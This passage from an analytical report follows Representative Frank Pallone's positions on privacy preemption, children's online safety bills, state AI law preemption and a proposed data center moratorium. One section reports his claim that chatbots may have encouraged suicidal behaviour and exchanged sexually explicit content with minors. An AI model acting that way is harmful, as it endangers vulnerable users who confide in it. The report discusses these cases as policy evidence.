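Both privacy bills would have preempted many state laws, yet Pallone objected when Republicans tried to do the same in 2025. The 2022 bill would have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions" of the federal act. Unlike the moratorium, this bar had no end date.

Pallone's bills are usually described as replacing state rules with federal ones, and the text of the 2022 bill mostly supports this. If a state privacy law let people opt out of profiling, the moratorium would have made the opt-out unenforceable and put nothing in its place. The 2022 bill would also have displaced much of that law, but the state's residents would have gained data minimization, the civil rights rule, the reviews of algorithms and, two years after the act took effect, a right to sue. The bill also preserved several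 kinds of state law, including civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, tort law and Illinois's biometric privacy law.

California objected to the 2022 bill, which would have barred the state from passing stronger rules on the subjects the bill covered. California already had a strong privacy law, which its voters had expanded in 2020, and an agency with the power to write new rules, including rules on opting out of automated decisions. The federal bill had no such opt-out. It would have let the state agency enforce the federal law and given Californians a broader right to sue than state law, which allowed private suits only over data breaches. Eshoo offered an amendment to let states go further, but the committee rejected it.

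California had the better argument about the future. The committee approved the bill four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and states would have had to wait for Congress to close any gaps that new technology exposed in the covered fields. Pallone made the same argument in March 2026, when he said that states needed room to pass stronger laws protecting children because AI could make technology change so quickly.

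The June 2024 draft is harder to judge. It dropped the algorithm provisions, so it offered less in exchange for preemption, but it probably would also have displaced fewer state laws on algorithms, because a court would have had trouble finding that the federal act "covered" them.

Pallone was therefore consistent in opposing preemption without a federal replacement. But in 2022 he sponsored a bill that would have taken away much of the states' right to go further than federal law.

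### Privacy and children's online safety since 2025

Pallone still wants a comprehensive privacy law, but he opposes the one Republicans have proposed. They introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 without input from the committee's Democrats, who had contributed to the two earlier bills, according to IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*. Pallone told the IAPP that it "protects corporations and their bottom line, not people's privacy". He complained to Bloomberg Government that Republicans "just do things on their own" (*Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*).

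The SECURE Data Act would preempt almost all state privacy laws, and a subcommittee hearing on 3 June split along party lines, as StateScoop (2026) reported. In *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act*, Pallone (2026) said that Republicans had assembled the bill from industry-friendly state laws. If he is right, it would impose the rules of states with weaker privacy laws on states with stronger ones. He wanted companies to use sensitive data only for limited purposes that people control, and he wanted people to be able to opt out of all data brokers at once.

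In December 2025, Pallone (2025) said that a comprehensive privacy law was still the best way to protect children, but that without one he would support bipartisan proposals that covered only children. He had just introduced his own bill, the Don't Sell Kids' Data Act. At another hearing that month, he argued that children should enter adulthood "with a clean slate, not a detailed dossier".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Don't Sell Kids' Data Act of 2025* would bar data brokers from collecting, using or selling the personal data of anyone they know is under 18, except as needed to comply with the act. Teenagers and the parents of younger children could ask a broker to delete the data, and the broker would have ten days to do so. Individuals could sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a court could triple the award if the violation was willful or knowing.

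The bill counts a broker as "knowing" someone's age if objective circumstances fairly imply it. For example, a company selling a list of high school athletes could not easily claim it didn't know they were minors. The bill has no clause preempting state law. A subcommittee forwarded an amended version to the full committee by voice vote on 11 December, according to *Don’t Sell Kids’ Data Act of 2025* (2025) from Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker.

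Republicans left it out of the children's bills that the full committee considered on 5 March 2026. Pallone opposed the bills at that markup, saying they would leave children "less safe online than they are today". He argued that the preemption clauses would stop states from passing stronger laws and could endanger lawsuits against companies like Meta and Roblox. He also objected that the knowledge standard would let platforms claim they did not know children were using them, and that giving parents complete control over teenagers' online lives could harm those in abusive homes. The committee combined the bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it with only Republican votes.

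In June, Pallone and Guthrie reached a deal on a kids' internet safety bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026), a source close to the talks said the new version would add privacy protections and make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The House passed the bill 267 to 117 on 29 June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) says the bill's central requirement is that platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. The bill also requires parental controls, including for AI chatbots.

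In the debate, Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling", and the text of its preemption clause fits that description (Congressional Record, 2026). The clause displaces a state law only where the two conflict, and it explicitly lets states give minors greater protection. It also preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. Pallone had won most of what he wanted on preemption, and the clause gives states far more freedom than his own 2022 privacy bill did.

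He won less on data. The bill bans targeted advertising to children and teenagers and applies data minimization to them, but data brokers can still sell minors' data if they join a public registry, and they may have to pay an annual fee of $22,500 or more. Pallone called this "a crucial first step" toward ending the sales. The registry requirement applies only if a broker actually knows that someone is a minor or willfully disregards it. That standard is close to the one he had called a "giant loophole" in March, and weaker than the one in his own bill.

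Other critics objected that the House bill lacked a "duty of care", a legal duty to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. Senators Blackburn, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted this duty and opposed the bill. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The law professor Mary Graw Leary warned that the bill would shield companies in court. Her warning seems overstated because a clause preserves tort and product liability law, although a company could still tell a jury that it had met the federal standard.

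Free-speech groups thought the bill already went too far. Joe Mullin of EFF argued that to avoid liability, platforms would have to work out which users were teenagers and would end up checking driver's licenses or scanning faces. The bill explicitly does not require platforms to collect extra information about age, but Mullin's point was about incentives, and a cautious company might well collect it anyway.

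Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, in early August 2026. The bill then went to the Senate floor, but the House and Senate still had to settle their differences.

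## What has he said since about preemption, chatbots and data centers?

The push for preemption continued after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. Over the next year, Republicans tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, the White House asked Congress for a preemptive law, and Obernolte drafted one with Trahan. Pallone publicly opposed the defense bill attempt. He seems to have made no statement of his own on the other three, and the House did not vote on any of them. He has said much more about data centers, which he now calls a top priority.

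### Preemption after July 2025

In November 2025, reports spread that Republican leaders wanted to put preemption into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In his prepared statement for a subcommittee hearing on chatbots on 18 November, Pallone called the plan the "same misguided effort" and saw "no reason for Congress to stop states from regulating the harms of AI" before it had passed a similar law itself. He also called the plan "very unfortunate" (Miller, 2025, *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*). He was repeating his best argument from the spring, which left room for preemption once Congress had acted.

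About 80 House Democrats opposed the plan in a letter that the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published on 26 November. A week later, 44 members signed a similar letter, according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025). Pallone signed neither, though probably not because he disagreed, since he had just made the same objection in public.

After Republicans failed to get the language into the defense bill, the White House turned to an executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump signed it on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal money. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, Arroyo explained in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025). It also directed the commerce secretary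 to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Cruz had tried to use BEAD similarly in June.

The nearest thing to a comment from Pallone came on 9 December, two days before the order, when House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Pallone is an ex officio co-chair because he is a ranking member, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). In *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, Pallone said that Congress should learn from state and local governments instead of imposing "blanket moratoriums".

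The White House followed the order with a four-page framework for legislation on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for what other people do with their products. States would have kept their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own purchasing, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the framework included some proposed federal rules, such as requiring features to reduce the risk of self-harm among minors. But the White House also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and not to create a new regulator. Guthrie endorsed the framework immediately.

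The most serious proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Trahan had been one of the sharpest critics of the moratorium on state AI laws and had signed Matsui's letter. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California, for example, would have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI, including how employers use it to screen job applicants.

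In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have faced audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, noted that state laws on the same subject cap total liability at $1 million to $3 million. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still called preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further as the technology changed.

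The Democratic commission rejected the draft the same day, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". This is not necessarily Pallone's position, because the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) names only the three regular co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer. Another version, the commission's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), names no members. Pallone is also not among the supporters listed in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

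Pallone's view of the draft is less clear than his view of the moratorium on state AI laws. The draft included federal rules and an end date only three years away, so it met his main objection of 2025. But by then he was arguing that federal rules on children's safety should be a minimum that states could exceed, and the draft would not have let states exceed its rules on AI development. His view of the frontier AI bills that other members put forward in late 2026 is also unclear.

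### Chatbots

Most of Pallone's statement of 18 November 2025 was about chatbots. He began with their benefits, such as finding and summarizing information. But he also said that in multiple cases people in a mental health crisis had killed themselves shortly after long conversations with a chatbot, and that the published transcripts showed the chatbots "may have enabled or even encouraged suicidal behavior". He cited reports that chatbots had made eating disorders worse and engaged with minors using sexually explicit content.

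Pallone was right to word this carefully, because a suicide soon after a long conversation with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it. People in crisis may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The transcripts are better evidence because they show how the chatbot responded. Pallone also argued that chatbots have so many users that even rare failures matter a lot. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a service that handles billions of queries a day will produce thousands of bad outcomes.

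He was also concerned about privacy. He said many people tell chatbots about their physical or mental health and believe the conversation is private, but companies save these conversations and may use them as training data or share them with undisclosed third parties. A data minimization rule like the one in his 2022 privacy bill would address part of this problem.

Pallone's remedies were much less specific than his list of harms. He asked for high-quality research, more oversight and more transparency from companies, so that Congress could design "appropriate AI guardrails". He did not propose an age limit, a ban on certain kinds of conversation or a new right to sue. Like Thierer, who proposed a "learning period", Pallone wanted Congress to learn more before it regulated. But Thierer wanted to hold back the states in the meantime, while Pallone wanted them to go ahead. Pallone's approach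 makes more sense if the harms are already serious, because Congress could learn from how the state laws work in practice.

### From fiber links to a data center moratorium

In June 2025, Pallone was urging faster fiber links to data centers, but a year later he wanted the country to temporarily stop data center construction.

At a hearing on 29 April 2026, Pallone said data centers were "throwing the grid into a generation crisis", according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Opening Statement at Energy Legislative Hearing* (2026). He dismissed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promised to cover their own energy costs, because it had no means of enforcement. But he mostly blamed Republicans for repealing support for clean energy, and he did not mention a moratorium.

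On 24 June, at an energy subcommittee markup, Pallone endorsed a national moratorium on building AI data centers "until we can find a way to ensure they don't harm" air, water and power bills. He was the highest-ranking member of Congress overseeing energy and environmental policy to back the idea, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). Representative Ocasio-Cortez, who was leading the campaign for a moratorium with Senator Bernie Sanders, introduced a bill for one at about the same time. She said Pallone's support had surprised her.

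Pallone said he was responding to his district in central New Jersey. Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville had sought moratoriums, and New Brunswick had stopped a planned data center after residents objected. Committee Republicans were investigating whether China was behind the opposition to data centers. Pallone answered that his constituents were "real people, with real worries, not paid Chinese actors".

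He gave three main figures in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026):

- Energy consumption by data centers doubled between 2017 and 2023.
- Data centers may use over 15 percent of US electricity by 2030, a projection he attributed to a Berkeley Lab report from the previous week.
- Ratepayers in the mid-Atlantic region, including New Jersey, paid over $9 billion in the previous year for the electricity that data centers needed. He attributed this estimate to the region's grid operator.

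The first figure stops just as the generative AI boom began, so it is of little use for judging recent growth. The second is a projection that depends on how many of the planned data centers companies build. The third is the most relevant to household bills because it is meant to separate the cost of data centers from everything else that raises prices.

Pallone also said electricity prices had risen 18 percent since Trump's inauguration. That figure is weaker evidence against data centers, because in April he had blamed Republican energy policy for rising prices. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, denies that data centers are to blame for higher prices.

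Even if all the figures are right, Congress could make data centers pay these costs without stopping construction. The case for a moratorium depends more on the other harms Pallone listed, including pollution from diesel generators, approvals without any analysis of water use, and constant noise. It also depends on timing, because companies could build many data centers while federal energy regulators write their own rules. The regulators had begun that month, but Pallone expected the work to take months or years. "Americans need help now, not in two years," he said.

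His proposal had some of the weaknesses he had criticized in the moratorium on state AI laws. It had no deadline, and its condition for ending was vague, because no large industrial building is completely harmless. It would also have applied everywhere, including in towns that wanted a data center for the jobs or tax revenue. Pallone had spent a year defending states' right to make their own choices about AI, so it is a bit awkward that he then wanted to extend the choice of a few New Jersey towns to the whole country. Still, his moratorium would have made companies wait for rules, while the moratorium on state AI laws would have freed them from state rules before any federal rules existed.

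### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The main bill at the June markup was the Ratepayer Protection Act, from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. If a utility has to build a power plant and a transmission line to serve a new data center and spreads the cost across all its customers, households pay for part of a project they didn't need. Under the bill's federal standard, large power customers would cover the full cost of new generation and transmission upgrades.

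But the bill would only require states to consider that standard, and state regulators could reject it (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). States could still use cheap power to attract data centers. That may help explain why Google and Microsoft supported the bill, while Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food and Water Watch urged lawmakers to vote against it.

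The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 24 June, and the full committee approved it unanimously in July. Pallone called it and the other energy bills "a good start" but said they didn't go far enough to make data center owners pay the full cost of the demand they create, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2026). By September he was complaining that Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had refused to bring the bill to the House floor, citing concerns from Republican members.

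The bill's prospects in the Senate were also poor. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said in June that data center legislation was not a priority. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, thought Congress would probably do nothing before its term ended in January 2027. But Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to halt data center development until the bill passed.

### Objections from his own party

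Pallone's call for a data center moratorium also divided Democrats. Castor said she understood his position because local governments in New Jersey kept sending him resolutions, but she did not share it: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Jeffries said he hadn't discussed the idea with Pallone and that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders on 14 July that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share, but added, "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

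Pallone replied in an interview with Siegel that "everyone is concerned about data centers", including party leaders, other members and the public. This doesn't really answer the objection, because Castor, Jeffries and Schumer could all be concerned about data centers and still think a national halt would be too much.

He had softened his own position by then. On 20 July he told the committee that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress did not set sufficient guardrails. In the interview, published on 29 July, he said he would first pursue federal pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if that failed. He contrasted this with New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul had paused new data center permits while her administration worked on its policies, but said, "We're kind of both saying the same thing." However, Pallone's plan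 lets companies keep building while Congress debates the rules.

Pallone kept to this order in September but sounded firmer. He said a moratorium "should be put in place" if Congress failed to adopt strong federal guidelines, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Republicans for Weak Response to Data Centers Crisis* (2026).

Congress would have to carry out this threat, and a Congress that cannot agree on pollution and siting rules is unlikely to agree to stop construction altogether. The companies therefore have little reason to fear that blocking the rules would lead to a moratorium. The threat might be more effective at shifting public debate or encouraging more states to follow New York.

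### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Pallone is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and is expected to chair it, though the party does not appear to have formally confirmed him yet. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reported on 23 November that Democrats were preparing to take over the committee.

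His clearest plan for the chairmanship is still the one he gave in July, to seek federal guardrails on data centers, with a moratorium as a fallback. His staff had already begun preparing, meeting over the previous four months with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. In the majority, Democrats will also have subpoena power, so he may be able to demand information that the companies would not volunteer.

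Pallone will have much more control over hearings and markups than he had in 2025, when he could not get the committee to break for the night. Passing a law will be harder. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that Guthrie remained firmly opposed to a data center moratorium after the elections. Trump, who supports the buildout, can veto any bill Congress passes. Pallone would also need Jeffries, now the speaker-designate, to bring a moratorium to the House floor.
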